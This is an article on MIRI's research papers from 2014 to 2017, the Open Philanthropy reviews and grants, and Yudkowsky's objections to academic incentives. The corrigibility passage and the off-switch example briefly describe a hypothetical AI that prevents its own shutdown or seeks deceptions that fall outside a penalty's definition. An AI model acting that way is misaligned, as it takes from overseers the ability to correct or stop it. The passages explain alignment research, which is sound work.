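# MIRI, academic publishing and Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of academic incentives

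## MIRI's papers and preprints, 2014 to 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It did some of the earliest work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their designers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded it in 2000. MIRI has never been part of a university. It published few papers in its first decade and many between 2014 and 2017, then decided in 2018 to keep most new results private. Yudkowsky has argued for years that academic incentives reward the wrong things.

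MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which aimed to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky came to believe that smarter-than-human AI could endanger everyone, and from about 2005 the institute worked on that danger instead. It mostly produced essays and events. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, ethics and AI, and the community site LessWrong grew out of them. From 2006 the institute also ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit.

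### How much checking a paper gets

Peer review means that other specialists, usually anonymous, assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. How closely they examine it depends on the venue. A journal editor typically sends a submission to two or three referees, who may take months and ask for several rounds of changes. Computer scientists rely more on conferences, where a committee reviews all submissions by one deadline and accepts or rejects each, so authors get criticism but rarely a second round of review. The best computer science conferences are as prestigious as journals.

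Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to a big conference, where people present unfinished work. Reviewers usually read it lightly, and a paper at a workshop of AAAI (a leading AI conference) doesn't count as an AAAI paper. On arXiv, the server where most preprints in these fields appear, moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but not whether it's right. MIRI also had its own numbered series of technical reports, which needed only MIRI's approval.

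### Luke Muehlhauser's case for papers

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from late 2011 to 2015, was telling it to publish before he got the job. Muehlhauser (2011) pointed out in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* that ten years of work had produced no article in an established peer-reviewed journal. He thought journal papers would make the institute look "less cult-like" and more credible to donors. They would also save its staff from answering the same beginner's questions, reach academics who had never heard of Yudkowsky, and draw criticism, some of it useful.

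Writing for journals required a lot of reading. Muehlhauser illustrated this with Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought faster). Yudkowsky had coined "volition" for something philosophers already discussed as informed desire, and wrote "muddle" where they would write "inconsistency". An author writing for a journal would have to learn the existing vocabulary before using it or arguing against it.

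Muehlhauser (2011) soon gave the opposite advice in a second post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He listed four reasons: articles on websites seemed to have had more influence than their journal counterparts, journal articles took a lot of time and money, reviewers disliked novelty, and it was easier to influence academics who had already met academia's requirements. One commenter answered that peer review improves papers and stops authors from misrepresenting rival positions, which readers outside a speciality can't easily spot. Another mentioned Grigori Perelman, who posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv and never sent it to a journal. Unlike an unknown institute, though, Perelman already had a reputation, so mathematicians had a reason to read his preprint.

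In 2012 Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, posted complaints that papers are a bad forum for discussion because they take months or years to appear, hardly anyone reads them, and academia selects for conformity. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (the title is Vance's position, not Muehlhauser's), agreed that almost all discussion of "Friendly AI", the institute's older term for aligned AI, happened in conversation, on forums and on mailing lists, and that nobody was waiting for papers to come out. But he thought papers were useful for other reasons. Busy people use peer review to decide what to read, and papers bring credibility with the particular people the institute cared about. Papers also prove that the institute can do serious research, and writing them forces authors to be clearer and to connect their claims to the existing literature.

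Muehlhauser said he hadn't thought to include producing original research in that list. He also said that if a journal wanted thirty hours of revisions that the institute's authors didn't think improved the paper, they would go elsewhere, since their careers didn't depend on it. The evidence that papers brought people in was thin. The two people he named had come through "Astronomical Waste", by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, rather than through one of the institute's own papers.

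### The turn to mathematics

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse it with the university. MIRI (2013) explained in *We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute* that it chose a bland name because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute's rationality training had moved to a separate organisation, which left the institute with research.

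In spring 2013, MIRI announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) that most of its research would now be mathematical, partly to gain academic "traction". Essays on AI risk are speculative, cross several disciplines and rest on assumptions that many readers reject, whereas a mathematician can enjoy working on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. MIRI had already seen this happen when Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it online.

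By then the older kind of work was getting into journals, as Muehlhauser had wanted. MIRI's *2013 in review: strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers aimed at journals in 2013, two published and two under consideration, plus four chapters in a peer-reviewed Springer book. Their subjects included embryo selection and arms races between AI developers. MIRI had not yet found venues for its mathematical work, which was supposed to spread more easily.

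### The 2014 agenda, problem by problem

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, set out the programme MIRI calls agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should reason, decide and trust itself. Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of the field to computer chess before Claude Shannon. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued intelligently that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. Shannon later described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible games. No computer can run that search, but programmers can see from it what their shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence, and they named six research topics.

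The first is realistic world-models. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction describes an ideal predictor that watches a stream of data and favours simple explanations, but this predictor is not part of the world it predicts. A real AI is a physical part of its world, and the question is what ideal prediction would look like for it. A related puzzle concerns goals. If programmers tell a system to make diamond and define diamond in terms of atoms, and the system then learns that physics is quantum mechanical, it needs some way to find the "atoms" in its new picture of the world.

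The next topic is decision theory. To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of several actions, but a deterministic program will only ever take one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two are certain to make the same move. Standard causal reasoning still holds the copy's move fixed while varying the program's own, and so leads to betrayal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of "logical counterfactuals", meaning a rule for what else would be different if a given program produced a different output. They had no such theory, and it was unclear even what should count as a copy, for example whether a program that does the same thing only 98% of the time should.

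Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that the reasoner hasn't had time to prove or compute. For example, someone might know every gear of a complicated machine that a ball rolls through and still not know where the ball will come out. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

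Vingean reflection, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, concerns an AI that designs a smarter successor. The AI can't check the successor's every move in advance, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It could try to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But results going back to Kurt Gödel show that a formal system that reasons about itself this way ends in contradiction.

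The last two topics are about human error. A corrigible system lets people correct it. In the toy version of the problem, the system should shut down when someone presses a button, but have no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein argue that penalizing deception is inadequate, because the system would look for deceptions that fall outside the definition. Value learning is the problem of getting a system to learn what people care about, which nobody can write down.

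Soares and Fallenstein chose these topics because people could start on them immediately, few others were working on them, they would help safety more than capabilities, and nobody could safely hand them to an AI. They considered program verification important but left it out because many people were already working on it.

In 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. They considered how people could train powerful AI to do useful tasks without dangerous side effects if it turned out to be a scaled-up version of the machine learning of the day. The problems they posed included getting a system to detect when its training data leave a question open, and getting it to pursue a goal only mildly. Taylor's "quantilizer" does the second by picking at random from, say, the top tenth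 of a set of ordinary actions. It is therefore less likely to choose something extreme than an ordinary optimiser, which takes the highest-scoring action.

### Logical induction

The agenda's biggest success came in September 2016, on logical uncertainty. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or refutes them. In MIRI's *New paper: "Logical induction"*, Soares explained that the group had earlier wanted a method that could recognise both patterns in what is provable and statistical patterns in mathematical facts. Neither ability was hard to achieve alone, but the simple methods for each seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found logical induction by trying to achieve both at once.

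The idea is modeled on a stock market. Every mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day *n*, written P*ₙ*(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. Traders watch the prices and place bets while a slow process keeps proving theorems. A trader beats the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (the usual definition of efficient computation) can beat its market.

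Some digits of pi are so far out that nobody can compute them in time to bet on them. Suppose a share in "this digit is a 7" pays a dollar if the claim is true. If the digits look random to any efficient method, about one share in ten will pay out. When the reasoner keeps pricing these shares at 30 cents, a trader can sell them for an average profit of 20 cents each. When it keeps pricing them at 4 cents, the trader can buy them and make about 6 cents each on average. By starting with a dollar and staking only a small fraction of its remaining money at a time, the trader caps its losses at that dollar while its winnings keep growing forever. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices have to settle near 10 cents. If the digits do have a pattern that an efficient trader could find, the prices have to follow that pattern for the same reason.

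In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) compared logical induction with the older "Dutch book" argument, which requires that no bookmaker can offer a rational person bets that are sure to lose that person money. This requirement is far too strong for mathematical statements, because only someone who already knew every theorem could meet it. Logical induction weakens the requirement so that it covers only efficient bookmakers with limited risk.

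Oscar Cunningham summarized the construction in a comment on Yuan's post. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one super-trader, weighted so that it can beat any market that one of them can beat. Traders must change their bets smoothly as prices change. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there are prices at which the super-trader would make no bet, and the algorithm finds those prices and posts them.

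Several good properties follow from this single criterion. A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones without paradox, which is directly relevant to the Vingean problem. It also has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, the probability it assigns to the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 50%" stays extremely close to 50%.

Soares called the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical", and simulating every efficient trader is infeasible. The guarantees also apply only in the long run. A logical inductor will eventually price digits of pi sensibly, but it can still be badly wrong about the particular digit that someone asks about today. The philosopher David Corfield objected under Yuan's post that the algorithm can't concentrate on a chosen question, whereas he was most interested in a mathematician's reasoned hunch about one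 particular conjecture. Benson-Tilsen replied that if a mathematician's hunches come from some efficient procedure, a trader could use the same procedure, and the market would have to become at least as accurate. That is true, but this guarantee also holds only in the long run.

### Where the papers appeared

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement part of the theory of Vingean reflection in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. MIRI's *New paper: "Proof-producing reflection for HOL"* (2015) reported that they hit difficulties that had not been apparent from the theory. Finding such difficulties was much of the point, because Fallenstein worried that people who only do the theory misjudge where the engineering will be hard. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) dealt with agents that have to predict each other. It described a hypothetical device that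 answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. The device randomises its answer whenever a definite one would produce a paradox.

MIRI keeps a public list of its publications. Its entries for the main technical papers, decision theory aside, look like this:

| Paper | Where it appeared | Kind of venue |
|---|---|---|
| *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* | AGI 2014 | Specialist conference |
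| *Corrigibility* | AAAI 2015, ethics workshop | Workshop |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | ITP 2015 | Conference on proof software |
| *Reflective Oracles* | LORI 2015 (short version) | Logic meeting with published proceedings |
| *Quantilizers* | AAAI 2016, ethics workshop | Workshop |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | UAI 2016 | Leading AI conference |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | UAI 2016 | Leading AI conference |
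| *Inductive Coherence* | arXiv, 2016 | Preprint |
| *Logical Induction* (full version) | arXiv, 2016 | Preprint |
| *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* | TARK 2017 | Conference on rationality and knowledge |

This is a fairly small body of work. By Soares's own count, MIRI released ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. According to the same list, no paper from the agent foundations agenda appeared in a journal between 2014 and 2017. Critch's paper on cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code appeared on arXiv in 2016 and in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

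In October 2016 MIRI said that it was submitting *Logical Induction* to journals. The last paper in the table, by the same five people, is a condensed version of it, so the central idea passed a conference's peer review. The full paper, with the proofs, apparently never came out in a journal. In June 2026 MIRI's list still gave only the arXiv version. It's unclear whether a journal turned it down or MIRI stopped trying.

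### Decision theory and a referee's report

MIRI had the most contact with academic philosophers on decision theory. In 2015 it co-organised a conference on self-prediction at Cambridge University, where at least six of the talks addressed issues from MIRI's agenda. Two papers followed, both defending a view called functional decision theory.

Functional decision theory grew out of the problem of the program and its copy. Under causal decision theory, the most popular account among philosophers, people should pick the act with the best consequences. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory, they should pick the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere that procedure runs, including in a copy or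 in the mind of someone predicting the agent. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. In one version, a very reliable predictor shows someone two transparent boxes. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1 million if she predicted that the person would leave the left box alone, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is inside, and mostly leave with $1,000, while followers of functional decision theory take only the right box and mostly leave with $1 million.

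Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares submitted "Functional Decision Theory" to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. One referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, published much of the report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz recalled recommending that the journal allow resubmission after major revisions, but the editors declined because the paper had already been through one round of revisions.

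Schwarz distinguished disagreeing with functional decision theory from thinking the paper unfit to publish. He gave the case of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once, with no effect on any future blackmailer. The theory forbids paying, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz found this insane because the blackmail has already happened, but he conceded that neither side had a neutral way to settle this clash of intuitions. He also disputed the claim that followers of the theory do better. He accepted that they might over a lifetime, but argued that anyone already facing the blackmailer does better by paying.

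The referee's tests for publication were whether the paper made a significant point, was clear, placed itself correctly in the literature and argued coherently. It passed only the first. The most serious complaint was that the theory tells an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give, and nobody has a good account of how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from one. Yudkowsky and Soares had already flagged this as their main open question. It is the "logical counterfactuals" problem from the 2014 agenda, and it is still unsolved. The referee thought the gap too large for a paper that presented a finished theory.

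Functional decision theory has defenders, though few are academics. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a LessWrong post, calls some of these criticisms unfair and others wrong. A commenter there argued that refusing to pay the blackmailer has the higher expected value when all the cases are counted, including those in which the blackmailer never shows up. The philosopher Will MacAskill observed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many in the rationality community took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not.

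But the sister paper, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), was published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most selective journals. It presented the same theory, but began with the two standard theories and new counterexamples to both, then offered its own theory as a way to handle them. Ben Levinstein is an academic philosopher. In 2011, Muehlhauser had advised finding such a co-author and starting from the existing literature. That seems to have worked here, though the paper took about three years to get from its first workshop presentation to print.

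### "Publish or perish", 2016

In October 2016 a critic asked about MIRI's publishing plans after reading the reviews of its papers that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had commissioned. Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's communications, replied that it definitely meant to publish more in top venues like UAI. But he thought the advantage of a non-profit outside industry and academia was that it could do work that neither profit nor "publish or perish" would reward, and that MIRI might as well move to a university if it recreated the pressure to publish.

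Bensinger considered logical induction useful in itself and good for starting academic collaborations, and thought reflective oracles plausibly were too. He thought Vadim Kosoy's paper on "optimal predictors", another approach to estimating what a reasoner can't compute, was useful but wouldn't do much for relations with academics, so MIRI might or might not get round to revising it for publication.

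## How outside experts judged the papers, 2016 and 2017

The reviews that worried MIRI's critic came about in 2016 because Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI. Its staff found the research unusually hard to assess, since few people outside MIRI worked on the same problems, so they asked specialists to judge several results at once. They also asked MIRI to predict the verdicts in advance, which makes the exercise more informative than ordinary peer review.

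### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy chose five recent results from those MIRI considered its best. Three were finished papers: Fallenstein and Kumar's on proof-checking software, *Inductive Coherence*, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. The fourth was Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors, and the fifth was logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* each deal with one of the two abilities that Garrabrant later combined in logical induction.

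Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra hire might contribute, so it asked for results by newer staff rather than MIRI's most impressive work. It also wanted to avoid papers written with Paul Christiano, who was one of its advisers. MIRI had sent in one of its UAI papers, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet the other criteria.

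The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Two of them read each written result and considered, among other things, how much it would help with AI risk. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student to judge whether the arguments were sound, new and difficult. It found only one outsider with the background to review the proof-checking paper. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who handled Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, did see a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter.

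### What Soares expected and what the reviewers wrote

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published the forecasts he had emailed to Open Philanthropy beforehand. For each paper, he estimated the chances that an outside reviewer would call it "good", "meh" or "bad".

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
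| Proof-checking paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | Strong praise from its one reviewer |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent, but neither reviewer was excited |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both critical, with doubts about the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

The proof-checking paper did far better than Soares expected. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that "about 20 people in the world" had the background to start such a project immediately. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built a general-purpose system that could reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. The main complaint was that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried the method on an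 actual self-updating program. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers also found the paper impressive but was "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected real AI systems to use logic when it helped but not to be built around proving theorems. Soares replied that rules of thumb approximate something, and if that thing wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either.

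*Inductive Coherence* got roughly the reception Soares had forecast. One professor thought the theorems correct and the paper clear, but couldn't see why anyone would want the particular properties it proved. The algorithm takes an enormous time to run, and anyone who stops it early can't tell how close the current probability is to the final one. The professor had also looked at two or three other MIRI papers, "not very carefully", and wrote that their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares answered that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit the field's usual methods. He also argued that even an extremely slow algorithm was progress, because the older theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all.

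The reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* were the harshest. The paper is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly, and found it odd to assume unlimited computing power when studying limited computing power. This reviewer also asked why the paper didn't use a simple standard method that gives more weight to predictors with better records. Soares pointed to an example in the paper meant to show this method failing. In it, each coin flip determines a long run of identical outcomes, which the predictor sees only when the run is over. After a run of heads, the standard method is nearly certain that the next run will be heads too, although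 the chance is still 50%.

He had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. The reviewer who had proposed the simpler method found several problems in the central proof and said it didn't establish the result as written. For example, the proof used a probability bound that holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, but the threshold depended on the random data. The proof also assumed without argument that a certain sequence was a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends on the past only through the step before. The reviewer suspected that all these problems could be fixed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications that supplied the missing Markov chain argument. Soares didn't mention the threshold, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix. The paper had been public for months without peer review, which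 is meant to catch such problems.

### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy called the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the proof-checking paper. Its staff compared the total output they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most of the advisers didn't think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to AI safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That objection looks stronger in 2026, when the leading AI systems all use deep learning.

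Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant rather than none because it was unsure of its own judgement, because MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem in detail, and because MIRI's staff had put a lot of time into the review. It also said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant.

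### Would good work have got the same reviews?

MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Yudkowsky had added in an email that the most useful ideas would look easy in hindsight. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm verdict is weak evidence about the quality of its research.

Bayes' rule shows how little a lukewarm verdict might change a reader's estimate of whether MIRI had made substantial progress. The reader multiplies the prior odds of progress by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of such a verdict if MIRI had made progress divided by the chance if it hadn't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the reader starts at 50% and thinks a lukewarm verdict had an 80% chance if MIRI had made progress and a 90% chance if it hadn't. The ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so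 the reader should go down to 47%. If progress would have won most reviewers over, and the 80% were therefore 30%, the ratio would be a third and the reader should go down to 25%.

So the defence depends on how reviewers would have reacted to real progress, which the forecasts don't show. Soares estimated how likely each verdict was overall, without giving separate estimates for the cases where MIRI had and hadn't made progress. Correctly predicting a negative verdict doesn't show that the verdict was unfair.

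Some evidence supports MIRI's view. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about the work. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and Dewey remained unconvinced after his 100 hours. The reviewers also distinguished between the papers, praising one and criticising another, and a reader can find a gap in a proof without understanding why MIRI cares about the theorem. MIRI's defence works much better against the complaint that the results were unimportant than against the complaint that they were easy or badly argued.

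### Gregory Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, the critic who had asked Bensinger about publishing, was a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He and Bensinger were writing on the movement's forum in October 2016, during MIRI's annual fundraiser. Lewis thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers. But he couldn't accept that specialists needed long conversations with MIRI before they could see the value of its work. He struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. Blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding, he wrote, made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research.

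Soares agreed that the two criticised papers were technically easy. The proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was Garrabrant's discovery that the two abilities clashed, and that reviewers who read the papers separately were not judging that discovery. He had meant his low forecasts as a warning that these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. Open Philanthropy took him to mean only that the outside reviews would be poor evidence, and then gave its own advisers' reviews considerable weight. Lewis replied that with MIRI's technical quality in doubt, he would have sent the best papers "by academic lights". Soares said there were only ten to choose from, but that by that standard he might have picked the grain of truth paper and Critch's on cooperating programs.

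He also took some of the blame for Dewey's doubts. When Dewey asked what would go wrong with an advanced AI if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty, Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have said that MIRI didn't choose its problems by matching each to a particular failure. Halfway through, Dewey wrote up what he had understood so far, and Soares found that many of his own explanations hadn't got across. That supports the idea that MIRI's work was hard to communicate, but it doesn't really answer Lewis. Donors who can't follow the mathematics need some sign of quality from outside MIRI, and Soares accepted that it was reasonable to wait for one.

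Lewis bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable. The winner would choose a charity to receive the money.

### Dewey's 10%

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment, on the same forum, of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which is the 2014 agenda without corrigibility and value learning. He reconstructed the case for it roughly as follows. At some point people won't be able to correct a powerful AI, and even small design mistakes could then be catastrophic. Designers will make many mistakes unless they first have a satisfying account of how an AI should reason.

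Dewey agreed with much of this, including that the existing theories were inadequate. But he gave only about a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to find or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also thought other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Soares compared the mistakes he feared to a choice the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which looked minor but was still causing security holes decades later.

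Another reason for Dewey's low figure was that few AI researchers supported the work. He thought this was partly because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, but the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and AI researchers had taken up other ideas of MIRI's, such as corrigibility. In decision theory, however, he thought MIRI had made a very significant advance, and he attributed the work's small following among philosophers to social dynamics and poor communication, because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously thought highly of it. He knew of no comparable support for the rest of the agenda.

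### The 2017 grant

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy described this person as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

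MIRI announced in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* that it would receive $1.25 million a year, about half of its expected budget, on condition that it raised the other half elsewhere. The amount was close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. Lewis conceded the bet, and Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI.

If reviewers were as hard to impress as MIRI claimed, this review was strong evidence that MIRI had made progress. In the first set of illustrative numbers above, a favourable verdict has a 20% chance if MIRI had made progress and a 10% chance if it hadn't, so the review should raise a reader's probability of progress from 50% to 67%. That assumes the reviewer was picked before anyone knew their opinion, because a funder who asks enough experts will eventually find one who likes almost anything. Open Philanthropy had previously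 failed to find anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic, and it didn't say how many people it had asked.

### The dispute over funding without peer review

Some months later Dunja, a philosopher of science, objected to the grant in a forum post, *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The grant was more than double a typical starting grant from the European Research Council, a major public funder of science. Yet it was based mainly on one anonymous review of a paper that no journal had published. Dunja asked to see the reasoning, and Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share it. Dunja wanted funders to invite competing proposals, have a panel of experts judge them, and consider the applicants' publications.

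This time Lewis defended MIRI. He replied under Dunja's post that journals were the wrong place to look in computer science, and mentioned the conference version of *Logical Induction*. He had found that Norwegian computer scientists each produced roughly half a paper to one paper a year, and MIRI seemed to him about level with them. Dunja answered that a few papers in two or three years was still a weak record for a group with this much money.

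Others argued that the usual tests didn't suit MIRI. One commenter made the same point as Bensinger about "publish or perish", and thought a funder should ask a trusted expert whether the work looked sensible. Dunja distinguished pressure to publish as much as possible from an expectation to publish something in a good venue. Another commenter, Benito, thought no relevant experts existed to put on a panel, because Open Philanthropy was trying to create a new field. Dunja offered Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, proposed in 1912, as a counterexample. The theory had serious problems and many geologists rejected it, but Dunja argued that experts could still have seen it was worth pursuing.

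Dunja had overlooked some of MIRI's conference papers at first, but was right that the review behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was secret. Outsiders could not check that review, although the grant was more than seven times as large as the 2016 one. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had published anonymous reviews, so outsiders could see that the proof-checking paper impressed its reviewer and could check the objections to *Asymptotic Convergence*.

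## Yudkowsky's arguments against academic incentives and peer review

Yudkowsky made his case against academia in an email, a book and a long online chat, among other places. Someone can accept one of his arguments without the others. In most of them he holds that academic incentives produce too little useful work, but in one he holds that AI researchers are too quick to publish useful work.

### Hard proofs and simple ideas

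MIRI passed the email on to Open Philanthropy before the 2016 reviews, and Soares published it with his comments on the reviews. In it, Yudkowsky explained why useful ideas tend not to impress people. Researchers compete to look clever, so they gravitate to problems where their proofs will look like "costly signals of intelligence", meaning displays that are hard to fake because only someone with the ability can produce them. A short idea is a weaker signal than a long, difficult proof, even if the idea is valuable, because readers will think they could have had it themselves.

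Yudkowsky expected that techniques usable in a real AI would have core ideas about three paragraphs long. His example, which takes no difficult mathematics, was the off switch. At first people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. They make progress when they realise that nobody knows how to build a system that is indifferent to whether someone uses the switch. Stuart Armstrong proposed a method, and MIRI found that it failed completely. Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as a lot of progress, because a graduate student who has seen it knows there is a problem to solve before building anything powerful.

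Yudkowsky applied the same standard to MIRI, writing that where its results looked hard, it was "flailing around" in a subject it didn't understand. The 2016 reviews fit this fairly well, since even an adviser who admired the proof-checking paper saw little use for it in AI safety.

But Yudkowsky's own example of a simple core came from a professor. Judea Pearl's theory of causal models rests on a simple idea, about which Pearl then proved many cleverer things, and in 2011 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. So academics can recognise a simple idea, at least once its author has shown what follows from it. They also have a good reason to wait for that, since most ideas that look obvious are obvious, and a reviewer can't tell from three paragraphs whether the idea in them took five years or an afternoon to work out.

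Soares made a related complaint in 2018, writing in a footnote to MIRI's account of its new research that AI has no venue where people can report that they used to be confused about something and are now a little less confused. The same document gives infinity as an example of such progress. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused by questions like what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can avoid this confusion by learning concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Once someone states the clearer idea, though, it usually sounds obvious and is hard to present as an impressive practical result. Soares apologised for how poorly the papers he had written for academic publication explained what he had been confused about.

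He was talking about AI venues, and he may have been right about them. Philosophers regularly publish papers that only clarify a concept, and *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted the paper he wrote with Levinstein. His apology also suggests that the venues were only part of the problem. A paper that must contain a theorem can still explain in its introduction what the theorem clarified.

### Projects that are sure to work

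In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat with invited participants, nearly all of them anonymous. When one asked how he felt about the growth of the AI safety community, he replied, "Very grim". He thought that almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems, and that he learned nothing from their papers that he couldn't have said in advance. He said that people like projects that they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, and that this "rules out all real research at step 1". He thought more money would mostly fund more poor work.

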